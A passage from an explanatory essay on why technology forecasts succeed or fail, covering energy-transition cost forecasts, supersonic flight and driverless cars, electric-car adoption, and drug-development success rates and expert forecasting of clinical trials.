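Way and colleagues used cost trends to estimate the cost of replacing most fossil fuels. They first tested Wright's law on past data for solar power, wind, batteries and electrolyzers. Most later costs for solar, wind and batteries fell within the forecasts' 95% ranges. The electrolyzer forecasts were less accurate because the record was short and volatile. As in earlier tests of Wright's law, the researchers used actual production figures instead of predicting them.

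The researchers then wrote three scenarios up to 2070. Fossil fuels largely disappear by about 2050 in the first and by about 2070 in the second, and remain dominant in the third. Every scenario provides the same energy services, with demand growing by 2% a year. They simulated many possible cost paths for each technology and calculated the total cost of each scenario.

The fast transition was cheaper than continuing with fossil fuels in about 80% of the simulations, before counting damage from climate change. The expected saving was about $12 trillion if future costs are discounted at 1.4% a year, and about $5 trillion at 5%. The fast transition needs a larger electricity grid, which would cost about $670 billion in 2050, compared with $530 billion if fossil fuels remain dominant. But the whole energy system would still cost less that year, at about $5.9 trillion compared with $6.3 trillion.

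The 80% figure applies only if countries build at the speed the scenario assumes. Way and colleagues say that they forecast costs rather than construction, and that a fast transition would probably need strong policies. Their result is useful to a government deciding what to support, but it doesn't estimate the probability that fossil fuels will be gone by 2050.

Project costs are also hard to forecast because they include more than the main piece of equipment. In hydrogen projects, most of the money goes on supporting equipment, engineering, permits and construction. Atouife and Jenkins argue that much of this work may get cheaper only through local experience, so a hydrogen plant built in China might do little to lower building costs in Europe. Forecasters who use a single worldwide cost curve assume that experience in one country lowers costs everywhere.

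The choice of learning curve can change which technology is forecast to be cheaper. Atouife and Jenkins compared the two main types of electrolyzer, alkaline and the newer proton exchange membrane (PEM). PEM machines stay more expensive than Western alkaline ones throughout the forecast if both types share one learning curve, but eventually become cheaper if each has its own. This is because the shared curve starts from about 24 gigawatts of existing capacity, almost all of it alkaline. Adding another 24 gigawatts is only one doubling, which lowers the cost by 20% at the learning rate Atouife and Jenkins use. If PEM had its own curve starting from, say, 1 gigawatt, the same addition would lower its cost by about 64%. Forecasters have little data for choosing between these assumptions.

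A single curve would also be misleading for wind power. If its non-turbine costs stay flat, as they have so far, wind power can never cost less than about $35 per megawatt-hour. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect it to cost about $43 in 2050 and solar power to cost about $8, or $12 to $15 if costs depend on production and growth slows. These figures are averages over a plant's life and exclude the cost of storage for when there is no sun or wind. Way and colleagues did include storage and grids, so criticism of this omission applies more to comparisons of solar and gas that use only these averages.

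### Long-lived plants, fuel prices and permits

Even a correct cost forecast may be a poor guide to when a technology will dominate, because energy equipment lasts a long time. Large energy projects typically run for 25 to 50 years, so owners replace about 2 to 4% of capacity each year. Suppose a new kind of power station becomes the cheapest choice tomorrow and wins every order. If 3% of the old capacity closes each year and demand grows by 2%, the new kind will supply only about 40% of electricity after ten years. A computer company can replace its whole product line several times in the same period.

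Large plants also commit their owners to a forecast of demand. A utility that expects growth of 7% a year must plan for electricity use to nearly double in ten years, which is about how long a reactor can take to plan and build. If growth is only 3%, about two-thirds of the planned expansion is unnecessary. Solar developers can add panels in smaller steps and stop sooner.

The success of a technology that competes with a fuel depends on the fuel's price, which has no steady trend. Way and colleagues put the price of oil in 2050 anywhere between $20 and $110 a barrel. A synthetic fuel that costs $70 a barrel would be much cheaper than oil at $110 but could not compete with oil at $20, however accurately engineers had predicted its cost. Japanese experts expected an efficient type of power station that runs on gas made from coal to be in practical use by 2005. It was not, and reviewers later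 gave cost as the reason.

Interest rates matter almost as much for plants that burn no fuel, because owners pay most of the cost upfront. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that the yearly payment needed to recover an investment ranges from about 5% to 20% of it, depending on the country and the year. If yearly running costs are another 1%, electricity from the same solar farm would be 3.5 times as expensive with the most expensive financing as with the cheapest. Rates fell in most countries between the 1990s and 2020 but rose sharply from 2022, which no learning curve could have predicted.

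Governments can push costs and construction in either direction. Germany bought solar panels when they were still expensive, and buyers elsewhere later benefited from the cheaper panels that followed. Installing rooftop solar still costs much more in the United States than in Germany or Australia, largely because of expenses such as permits and labor. In 1992, experts in Japan expected a method for disposing of solidified high-level nuclear waste to be in practical use by 2009, but it was not, and the reviewers blamed social problems. Announced plans are also a poor guide to what will be built. By 2024, companies had announced 520 gigawatts of electrolyzer projects worldwide, according to Atouife and Jenkins, but had made final investment decisions on only 20.

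## Why have transport technologies arrived later than forecast?

Citywide traffic control is one of the transport technologies that Japanese experts kept postponing. In 1971 they expected the largest cities to have it by 1983. The system would manage traffic across a whole network of streets and guide drivers along the best routes. Yokoo lists the versions of this topic in the first five surveys:

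| Survey | Topic, in brief | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Area-wide control combined with route guidance, in cities of more than a million people | 1983 |
| 1977 | The same | 1996 |
| 1982 | A similar system for cars, in wide use in cities of more than half a million | 1997 |
| 1987 | Wide use of a system that tracks the number and types of vehicles and provides "optimum control" in urban areas | 1998 |
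| 1992 | The same | 2003 |

The forecast date slipped by 20 years in the 21 years between the first survey and the fifth, but the topic also changed. The 1982 version required wide use in smaller cities, and the last two versions dropped route guidance but required "optimum" control, which is hard to prove. Reviewers in 2009 judged the 1982 version partially realized and the less demanding 1971 version not realized, so their verdicts were not entirely consistent.

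In 2005 the organizers changed the goal to managing the demand for road space. In the next survey they split it into separate topics, including working from home and automated driving on expressways.

A route guidance system that relies on roadside equipment brings a city little benefit until a large share of its junctions have detectors and linked signals, which are expensive to install. Meanwhile, drivers got route guidance from satellite navigation in their cars and phones. In 1992, experts expected a car navigation instrument using an optical-fiber gyrocompass to be in wide use by 2004. Reviewers attributed its failure to an alternative technology.

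Planners' forecasts of how many vehicles will use a new road, which predict demand rather than technology, have been much more accurate. *The Changing Accuracy of Traffic Forecasts* (Hoque, Erhardt and colleagues, 2022) compared forecasts with later counts for 1,291 road projects in the United States and Europe. Traffic was 6% below forecast on average, and the average size of the error, whether too high or too low, was 17%.

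### Why vehicles stopped getting faster

Airliner speeds rose steadily for a time and then leveled off. The Douglas DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 330 kilometers per hour and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at about 960, a rise of about 5% a year. At that rate, airliners would have flown at more than 7,000 kilometers per hour by 2000, but they flew slightly slower than the 707. Kay notes that crossing the Atlantic normally meant taking an ocean liner in 1939 and a six-hour flight in 1969, and that the flight took just as long thirty years later.

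The main obstacle is air resistance. The drag force on a vehicle is

F = ½ρC_dAv²

where ρ is the density of the air, C_d is a number that depends on the vehicle's shape, A is its frontal area and v is its speed. Energy is force multiplied by distance, so the energy needed to push through each kilometer of air rises with the square of speed. For a typical car, this takes about 0.085 kilowatt-hours per kilometer at 100 kilometers per hour and four times as much at 200. The power needed rises eightfold, because the car also covers each kilometer in half the time.

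Engineers can reduce drag with a better shape, but they cannot keep halving it. Japan's bullet trains ran at up to 210 kilometers per hour in 1964 and now reach 320, an increase of less than 1% a year. On the same train, that increase would multiply the energy lost to drag by 2.3. In computing, by contrast, making transistors smaller for decades made them faster and also reduced the energy they used per operation.

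Aircraft partly avoid the problem by flying high, where the air is thin. But near the speed of sound, an aircraft starts to create shock waves, which add another kind of drag. At cruising speed, the supersonic airliner Concorde produced about 7 units of lift for each unit of drag, compared with about 17 for a Boeing 747. It therefore had to overcome more than twice as much drag for every ton it carried.

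### Supersonic passenger flight

Engineers solved the technical problems of supersonic flight well enough to build an airliner. Concorde first flew in 1969 and carried paying passengers from January 1976, at about twice the speed of sound. A mid-1960s forecast that supersonic airliners would be in service within about a decade would have been correct.

Forecasts of supersonic airliner sales were far too high. In the late 1960s, American officials expected airlines to buy about 500 of the aircraft by 1990. Congress stopped funding the American design in 1971, and only 14 Concordes entered airline service, all with British Airways and Air France, which retired them in 2003.

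Cost and noise are two reasons supersonic airliners did not spread as forecast. Concorde burned roughly three times as much fuel per passenger as an early 747, and oil prices roughly quadrupled between 1973 and 1974. Supersonic aircraft also create a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a bang. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration exposed Oklahoma City to more than 1,200 of these booms over six months, and about a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with them. In 1973 the agency banned civil supersonic flight over American land, which ruled out supersonic service on routes such as New York to Los Angeles. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to lift the ban.

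The ban on supersonic flight over land probably did not decide Concorde's fate alone, because high fuel costs would have made many overland routes difficult too. A forecaster who looked only at the engineering would have missed both problems. The "giant supersonic jets" that Kay found among the Hudson Institute's 1967 forecasts had the same weakness.

### Forecasts of driverless cars

Driverless cars are an early test of how quickly artificial intelligence moves from demonstrations into daily use, and many executives forecast when they would arrive. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), the roboticist Rodney Brooks reviewed 20 of these forecasts, mostly from around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and Brooks found that none of those had come true, even late.

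Brooks collected these forecasts to show how strong the hype had been, so they are not a fair sample. Brooks also defines "driverless" strictly, excluding cars that sometimes get help from a remote worker. The table below counts such cars as driverless and includes forecasts from Gizmodo's *How are you enjoying your autonomous car?* and Rinehart's *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While* (2024).

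| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google | 2012 | Ordinary people can ride in self-driving cars | 2017 | Public trials with a safety driver in 2017, driverless rides in 2020 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2013 | Tesla makes self-driving cars | 2016 | Missed |
| Wang Jing, Baidu | 2015 | Driverless cars on sale to Chinese consumers | 2020 | Missed; Baidu runs driverless taxis instead |
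| nuTonomy, a start-up | 2016 | Its self-driving taxis operate in ten cities | 2020 | Missed; another company reached about ten cities in 2026 |
| Ford | 2016 | Fully self-driving vehicles | 2021 | Missed; Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft | 2016 | Most Lyft rides are driverless | 2021 | Still far off in 2026 |

The errors were larger for forecasts that required wider use. Demonstrations came early. Brooks rode in a Google car on public roads in April 2012, and in 2015 Google sent a blind man through Austin, Texas, with nobody else in the car. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, about three years later than Brin had forecast. Service in ten cities came about six years later than nuTonomy had forecast. The timing error in Zimmer's forecast can't be measured yet, because driverless cars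 still provide only a small share of rides.

Many of the forecasters also expected people to buy driverless cars, but the cars reached the public as taxis. A company can keep its taxis within a mapped area, inspect them every day and send someone to help when they get stuck, whereas a private owner expects to drive anywhere.

Pessimists also made mistakes. In 2018 Brooks predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By the start of 2025, Brooks had acknowledged that Waymo's San Francisco service looked and felt like one, but did not count it because remote workers help the cars. If services with remote help count, the forecast was at least seven years too late, a larger error than Brin's or nuTonomy's.

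Brooks's forecast that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028 has held up better. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks relaxed the rule to count taxis that get remote help, and still expected to be right. But a "no earlier than" forecast can fail only if the technology arrives early, so a cautious date is again more likely to prove right.

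### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Waymo offered rides in 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimates that the fleet had more than 1,200 cars around San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, with smaller numbers elsewhere. In China, Baidu's service was present in 30 cities by October, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), although that total includes places where Baidu was only testing.

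Waymo's paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 a week in March 2026 (Oh, *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*), doubling about every seven months. At that pace, they would have passed a million a week around October 2026. In February, Waymo (2026) had forecast more than a million a week by the end of the year, but in mid-November it was still reporting only "more than half a million."

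Part of the reason is a dispute over driverless cars on freeways, which Popa describes in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (2026). Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. It stopped them in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software fix and resumed the rides in late July. On November 5, three of its cars entered a construction closure near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state until the company shows that they respond properly to such situations. Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets.

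Driverless taxis carried the public on American freeways in September but not in December, so a forecast of such a service would have gone from true to false. Few forecasts of computer hardware can be reversed in this way.

*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses figures from the state regulator to show how the freeway pause affected demand. Waymo's weekly rides in California fell to about 288,000 in July and August, then rose to a record 357,000 in September, 8% above April's peak. But its cars drove nearly 48% of their miles in the state without a passenger in the third quarter, up from 41% in the second. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that cars were preparing for new areas.

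### Proving that a car is safe

A chipmaker can find out within days whether a new processor works. A carmaker needs far longer to show that a driverless car rarely kills anyone, because human drivers rarely do either. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND study *Driving to Safety*, worked out how long. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless fleet had the same rate, the chance of no deaths in n hundred million miles would be

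P = e^(−1.09n)

If self-driving cars had the same death rate as human drivers, they would have about a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. A company would therefore need to reach that distance without a death to be 95% confident that its cars were at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years, and a single death would raise the required mileage.

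Waymo's cars had driven 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about 17 years after Google started the project. Less severe crashes are more common, so evidence about them builds up sooner. The company calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had in the same five areas.

A good average safety record does not satisfy a regulator if driverless cars keep making one dangerous mistake, such as driving into closed lanes. Nobody was hurt in the recent incidents on the freeway near San Francisco, but road workers depend on drivers staying out of those lanes. Companies also have to satisfy several authorities. In California, one agency decides where driverless cars may operate and another regulates paid rides, while a federal agency oversees recalls.

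Road conditions also cause delays. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic signals across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a stop sign, but they sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm, and so many requests came at once that cars blocked intersections. Brooks thinks driverless cars could have come much sooner if governments had changed the roads to suit them. Special lanes or signals that communicate with cars would make driving easier for a computer, but someone would have to pay for them before many cars could use them, and judging by the Japanese traffic-control topic, such changes can be slow.

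It is uncertain how often self-driving cars still need human help. Brooks reports a belief that remote workers step in every few miles. Hubbard cites California figures showing 161,824 stops for remote help in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 200 miles. Both may be true if cars often get advice without stopping.

### Electric cars

Unlike driverless cars, electric cars have a steady and well-measured cost trend. The research firm BloombergNEF put the average price of a lithium-ion battery pack, adjusted for inflation, at more than $1,100 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and $137 in 2020, a fall of about 19% a year. At those prices, a 60-kilowatt-hour battery for a mid-sized car fell from about $66,000 to $8,200.

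Forecasts of electric car adoption have been both too high and too low. Around 2010 Carlos Ghosn, who ran Renault and Nissan, expected electric cars to make up 10% of world sales by 2020. The actual share was about 4%, even counting plug-in hybrids, and it passed 10% in 2022. In 2015 OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, expected 46 million plug-in cars on the world's roads in 2040, but the total passed that number in 2024, 16 years early. Self-interest may explain part of both errors, since Ghosn's companies sold electric cars and OPEC's members sell oil. OPEC also gave too little weight to a price that had been falling quickly for years, as the official solar forecasters did.

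Electric car sales depend on more than battery prices. Electric models and plug-in hybrids made up nearly half of new car sales in China in 2024. In the United States, the electric share was less than 8.5% in 2025, according to Brooks, who had predicted in 2018 that it would not reach 30% before 2027. The share reached a record 10.5% in the third quarter as buyers hurried to use government subsidies before they ended. Battery prices were falling for carmakers in both countries, but the two markets had different policies, competitors and customers.

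### Why the cars on the road change slowly

Forecasts of widespread use can also go wrong by confusing new sales with the cars already on the road. Suppose that owners replace 6% of cars each year, that the total number stays the same and that the cars they scrap are old ones without the new feature. If the feature's share of new sales rises evenly from zero to 100% over ten years, its average share in that time is 50%. The share of all cars that have it at the end is

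0.06 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.30

So when every new car first comes with the feature, only about 30% of all cars have it. That share then rises by six percentage points a year, reaching half in the fourteenth year and 90% in the twentieth. If people replaced their cars every three years, as many do with their phones, about 85% of cars would have the feature after ten years.

In Norway, electric cars made up about one in eight new cars sold in 2014 and nearly nine in ten in 2024, but only 26% of the cars on the road in September 2024. A forecaster who had correctly predicted the electric share of sales, and assumed the share on the road would match it, would have overestimated the share on the road by more than 60 percentage points.

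## Why are medical advances hard to date?

Forecasters can use the rate at which owners replace their cars to estimate how long a new feature will take to become common, but they have no comparable figure for how long researchers will need to stop cancers from spreading. In 1977 Japanese experts expected a way to prevent metastasis, the spread of a cancer to other parts of the body, to be in practical use by 1993. Five years later the topic appeared in two fields, and experts expected effective measures by 1999 in one and 2003 in the other. The dates were 2002 and 2005 in the 1987 survey, and 2007 and 2011 for practical use in the 1992 survey. In the ninth survey, experts expected a drug that prevents metastasis by 2023 and its general use in clinics by 2032.

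The first date in each survey was 13 to 17 years away. Yokoo notes that the surveys' forecasts normally cover the next 15 to 20 years, so the dates may reflect that usual range more than any knowledge about cancer.

Doctors can now delay the spread of some cancers. In 2018 American regulators approved apalutamide for certain prostate cancers after a trial in which it postponed metastasis by about two years. But no drug prevents cancers in general from spreading. A lenient reviewer could call the prevention of metastasis partly realized, the verdict that most health topics from the 1971 survey received.

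The experts were too cautious about cloning from body cells, and Dolly the sheep was born before any of the dates they had forecast. She was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs, but one lamb was enough to show that the method worked, whereas a cancer treatment that helped one patient in 277 would fail its trial. Forecasts of advances that need only one success can still be wrong, as Kahn and Wiener's forecast of human hibernation was, even though one volunteer would have been enough to show it.

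### From the laboratory to an approved drug

Drug developers usually start with a target, such as a protein that seems to drive a disease, and look for a molecule that acts on it. They test promising molecules in cells and animals, then in people. Phase I trials give the drug to a few dozen volunteers or patients to find a safe dose. Phase II trials look for signs that it works, often in a few hundred patients. Phase III trials compare it with a placebo or the usual treatment in a larger group. The developer then sends the evidence to a regulator.

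Success in animals is weak evidence of success in people. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (2026) reviews treatments for acute injuries that researchers had tested in small rodents. Of 83 drug therapies, only three (3.6%) were approved as new drugs for the injury studied, while 41 (49%) were approved for some use in at least one region. A forecast that a drug "will reach patients" could therefore be correct even if the drug is never approved for the injury it was meant to treat.

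*Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) measured how often drugs passed each stage of clinical development between 2014 and 2023. The data cover 10,954 programs, each testing one drug for one disease. The last column below shows the product of the pass rates for the remaining stages.

| Stage | Main question | Pass rate | Chance of approval on entering this stage |
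|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | What dose is safe? | 47.3% | 6.7% |
| Phase II | Does it seem to work? | 28.0% | 14% |
| Phase III | Does it work in a large comparison? | 55.0% | 50% |
| Regulatory review | Is the evidence good enough? | 91.8% | 92% |

The chance that a drug entering Phase I would be approved ranged from 4.5% for respiratory diseases and 4.7% for cancers to 19.1% for blood disorders. The overall figure was 10.4% in a similar analysis published in 2014. Part of the fall since then is because companies now look for signs of benefit in Phase I and stop weak drugs there, and the Phase I pass rate has dropped from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40%. But pass rates in Phases II and III also fell, which would not be expected if earlier stopping were the only cause. Success rates across the industry held steady in 2025, according to Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends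 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*.

Trials also take a long time. IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) puts the median time for clinical development at ten years in 2025. The company, which runs trials for drug makers, attributes this to slow enrollment, long trials and gaps between trials.

### One named drug or any drug

A forecaster should usually give a drug entering Phase I about a 7% chance of approval. A deadline lowers that chance. If half of the successful drugs take more than ten years, the chance of approval within ten years is about 3%.

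A forecast that some drug for the disease will succeed can be much safer. If n drugs enter Phase I and each has an independent probability p of approval, the chance that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each drug has a 6.7% chance of approval, ten drugs give a 50% chance of at least one approval, twenty give 75% and forty give 94%. If the approval must come within ten years, the chance for ten drugs falls to about 29%.

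These figures are too high if the drugs depend on the same idea about the disease. Suppose the idea has a 20% chance of being right. If it is right, each drug has a one-in-three chance of approval, and if it is wrong, none can work. Each drug still has about a 7% chance on its own, but the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is only about 20%, and adding more drugs barely raises it. A forecaster needs to count the independent ideas as well as the drugs.

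The total number of new drugs is easier to predict, because many independent successes and failures average out. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that companies launched 79 new active substances worldwide in 2025 and 388 over five years, or about 78 a year. It forecasts 70 to 80 a year for the next five years, based on drugs now in late trials and past success rates. That forecast may well come true, but a patient cannot learn from it whether one of the drugs will treat a particular disease.

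### Can experts tell which trials will succeed?

Jonathan Kimmelman, who studies research ethics at McGill University, and his colleagues have studied whether specialists can do better than such averages. They ask the specialists for a probability before the result is known, then calculate a Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Perfect forecasts score 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

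In one test, 137 oncologists each forecast whether five trials in their own specialty would succeed. Their average score was 0.29, where lower is better, which is worse than they would have scored by answering 50% every time. A simple algorithm based on past success rates scored 0.19. The oncologists expected 34% of the trials to succeed, close to the actual 40%, but they could not tell which ones would.

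A later test by Doussau, Kane and colleagues (2023), *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results*, had a better result. It collected 1,217 forecasts from 148 specialists in breast cancer, leukemia and lymphoma. Half of the specialists first practiced on five finished trials and learned how accurate they had been. The trained group scored 0.21 and the others 0.22, which was not a significant difference, but both groups beat 0.25. The forecasts covered only 25 trials, so the set may have been unusually predictable.

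The people running a trial know it best, but they also have reasons to be hopeful about its outcome. For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) wrote to the lead investigators of 4,443 newly registered trials, and 740 replied. The table shows their forecasts for the trials whose outcomes were known by 2019.

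| Event | Trials | Average forecast | Actual rate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit on the main measure | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 |
| Enough patients recruited | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 |
| Finished on time | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 |

The investigators were better at predicting whether their treatments would work than whether their trials would finish on time. In a randomly chosen pair of one successful and one unsuccessful trial, the investigator of the successful trial had been more confident of success about 76% of the time. The same comparison for finishing on time gave 55%, when guessing would give 50%. Using the general rate of on-time completion as the forecast for every trial would have scored 0.14, far better than the investigators' 0.52 (lower scores are better).

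The 13.4% figure somewhat understates how often trials finish on time, because it counted a trial that ended one day late as late and left out many trials that were still on schedule. Among 7,327 similar trials that had already ended, 27.3% finished on time. But the investigators' estimate of 72.2% was far too high by either measure. They were predicting one trial a few years ahead, while predicting a cure requires estimating the length of several trials, most of them not yet designed.

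Trial results have also been hard to predict with computer models. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CT Open*, tested such models on 554 trials whose results were not public at the test's cutoff date. Simple statistical models did about as well as large language models and sometimes better. The comparison dates from April 2026, so it does not cover the newest language models.

### Forecasts of new medical technologies

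Some reviews of medical forecasts report much better results, partly because the forecasters started later in a technology's development. ECRI, a nonprofit organization that evaluates medical products and procedures, reviewed its own forecasts of how four technologies would spread and what they would cost:

- a compact form of proton radiation therapy for cancer
- digital breast tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography
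- replacement of the heart's aortic valve through a thin tube, without open-heart surgery
- robot-assisted cancer surgery

Lerner, Robertson and Goldstein (2015), in *Case studies on forecasting for innovative technologies*, compared forecasts from 2007 to 2010 with ECRI's updated versions from 2013 and 2014. Five of the twenty early predictions were inaccurate, and all five concerned two technologies whose prospects depended more on factors that change quickly. They recommend revising forecasts often.

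The result is encouraging, but the evidence is weak. With 15 successes out of 20, the Wilson interval for the success rate runs from 53% to 89%, and predictions about the same technology are not independent. ECRI Institute (2015) described the review as a self-evaluation and hoped that independent ones would follow. The review also compared the predictions with a newer ECRI forecast, so it would have missed any mistake that appeared in both.

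The same kind of technology is harder to forecast further in advance. In 2001, panels of specialists estimated how likely various advances in Alzheimer's disease and heart disease were to be in wide use within 20 years. In *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations*, Shekelle and Goldman (2018) had new panels, including some of the original members, assess these forecasts. The new panels judged 15 of 17 forecasts close to correct or at least right in direction. But the 2001 heart panel had not foreseen valve replacement through a tube, which doctors first performed in a patient in 2002. ECRI made its forecasts after the procedure had entered clinical use.

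The scoring rules were also lenient. An advance that the 2001 panel thought unlikely counted as "close to correct" if it had not happened but researchers were still working on it, so forecasters could score well in a field where little succeeds. The Alzheimer's panel gave its five advances probabilities of 30 to 40%, and the new panel expected none of them by 2021. These forecasts were reasonable, with a Brier score of about 0.13 if none of the five happened, but they did not identify a treatment that would arrive.

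The heart panel was certain that magnetic resonance scans would replace the usual examination of the coronary arteries, in which doctors thread a tube into them. Some hospitals did begin to use scans instead, but of a different kind. Like the Japanese experts on solar cells, the panel was right about the goal but expected the wrong technology to achieve it.

### Cheap sequencing and expensive drugs

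Biology has at least one trend as impressive as Moore's law. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022. In 2004 the institute set a goal of $1,000 within ten years, and in January 2014 Illumina announced a system that it said could reach that price.

During much of this period, drug development became less efficient. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* (2026) reports that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, has halved about every nine years since 1950, a total fall of about 80-fold. Jack Scannell and three other researchers described this trend in 2012 and called it Eroom's law, which is "Moore" spelled backwards. But in 2020 Scannell and other researchers reported that the decline had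 stopped around 2010, and the number of approvals has since risen.

A forecaster in 2001 could have been right about the price of sequencing and still badly wrong about drugs. Sequencing can reveal that a gene contributes to a disease, but researchers must then find a way to correct the problem without doing harm. Researchers identified the gene behind cystic fibrosis in 1989, and many hoped that gene therapy would soon replace it. The first drug aimed at the faulty protein was instead a pill, which regulators approved in 2012 for about one patient in 25. In 2019 they approved a combination of drugs, also taken as pills, that helps most patients.

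Drugs designed with artificial intelligence have shown a similar limit so far. Roland reports that small companies using it had a 75% success rate in Phase I, well above the rate at comparable companies, but no advantage in Phase II. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026) describes an analysis in which 80 to 90% of such drugs succeeded in Phase I and about 40% in Phase II, where the result was close to the historical rate. Both samples are small. A likely explanation is that the software helps chemists design molecules that are safe and behave predictably in the body, while Phase II tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients.

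### COVID-19 vaccines

Medical advances can also arrive sooner than forecast. Before 2020, the fastest vaccine developed was the mumps vaccine of the 1960s, which took about four years. In June 2020, Kimmelman and other researchers asked 28 vaccine specialists when a COVID-19 vaccine would be available to the general public in the United States or Canada. Their typical best guess was September or October 2021, and their typical earliest date was June 2021. American regulators authorized the first vaccine on December 11, 2020, and every adult in the country was eligible by April 19, 2021, about five months before the best guess.

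Anthony Fauci, who led the US government's research on infectious diseases, said early in 2020 that a COVID-19 vaccine would take a year to 18 months. His estimate was too long for the first authorization but about right for general availability. Specialists may also have underestimated how well the vaccines would work. Regulators had asked for at least 50% protection against illness, and the first two vaccines gave about 95% in their trials.

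Cheap sequencing helped at the start. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the company Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days. The first volunteer received it on March 16. Finding out whether it worked took until November, even though several things shortened the wait:

- Researchers had studied related coronaviruses for years and already knew which protein to target.
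- Companies prepared for each phase before the previous one had finished, and large Phase III trials began in July.
- Governments paid for factories and doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so companies risked less by hurrying.
- The virus was spreading so fast that enough trial participants fell ill within a few months to show a difference between vaccine and placebo.

The regulator then took three weeks to review the first application, compared with the usual ten months or more. It granted full approval in August 2021, after longer follow-up.

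Past success rates gave some reason for optimism about COVID-19 vaccines. CPHI Online's *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011-2020* reports that a vaccine entering Phase I had a 9.7% chance of approval. By December 2020, companies and universities were testing about 50 COVID-19 vaccines in people. If their chances had been independent, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded. But most targeted the same protein, so they could have failed together. The success rates also couldn't be used to predict how quickly a vaccine would be developed, because nobody had run a vaccine program this way before.

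### Biology or regulation?

The history of HIV vaccines suggests that approval could not always be as quick as it was for coronavirus vaccines, despite what critics of drug regulators claim. In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Researchers have since tested many candidates, with ample public funding, but none has been approved. Most people's immune systems clear the coronavirus, so a vaccine only has to prepare the body for something it can already do. People almost never clear HIV, which changes rapidly and hides inside the cells that should fight it.

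The reasons trials fail also suggest that biology is the main obstacle. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, combined published figures going back to 1963 and found that 77% of failures in human trials had biological causes, such as harmful effects or a lack of benefit. Some of the researchers belong to groups that oppose animal testing or to companies that develop alternatives, so they have an interest in showing that animal tests predict human biology badly. But the team counted undisclosed reasons as non-biological, which would tend to make the 77% figure too low.

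Regulators approve 91.8% of applications, but they influence a drug's development long before that stage. Since 1962, American law has required companies to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe, which is a large part of why trials are long and expensive. Scannell and colleagues listed growing caution among regulators as one cause of Eroom's law, alongside the difficulty of improving on good older drugs. Without the requirement, companies could sell drugs sooner, and the approvals that forecasters predict would come earlier. But many of those drugs would not work, so the date of the first effective treatment might hardly change.

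A simple calculation shows how the two causes affect a forecast date. Suppose companies start one new drug program a year for a disease, each program has a 6.7% chance of success, and a successful program takes ten years. On average, the first success is the fifteenth program, which produces a drug after about 24 years. The wait could be much shorter or longer, with about a one-in-eight chance of a drug within 11 years and about a one-in-ten chance of waiting more than 43.

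If regulators and companies cut the development time to five years, the average wait falls to 19 years. Doubling the success rate instead cuts the wait to between 16 and 17 years. Faster development makes every possible date five years earlier but leaves the range just as wide, because the forecaster still does not know which program will succeed. Regulation can therefore explain why medical advances come late, but biological uncertainty better explains why their dates are hard to predict.

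Starting more programs each year narrows the range of likely arrival dates. If ten start each year instead of one, a drug has about a 90% chance of arriving between the tenth and thirteenth years, unless the programs all depend on the same mistaken idea.

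## Which explanations of the gap survive testing?

A good explanation of the gap between fields should also explain why, within a single field, some forecasts came true and others failed. Explanations that fit one field are easy to find once the outcome is known. For example, biology explains much of why it is hard to predict when medical advances will arrive, and air resistance explains why airliners stopped getting faster.

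Five explanations are plausible enough to test:

| Explanation | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|
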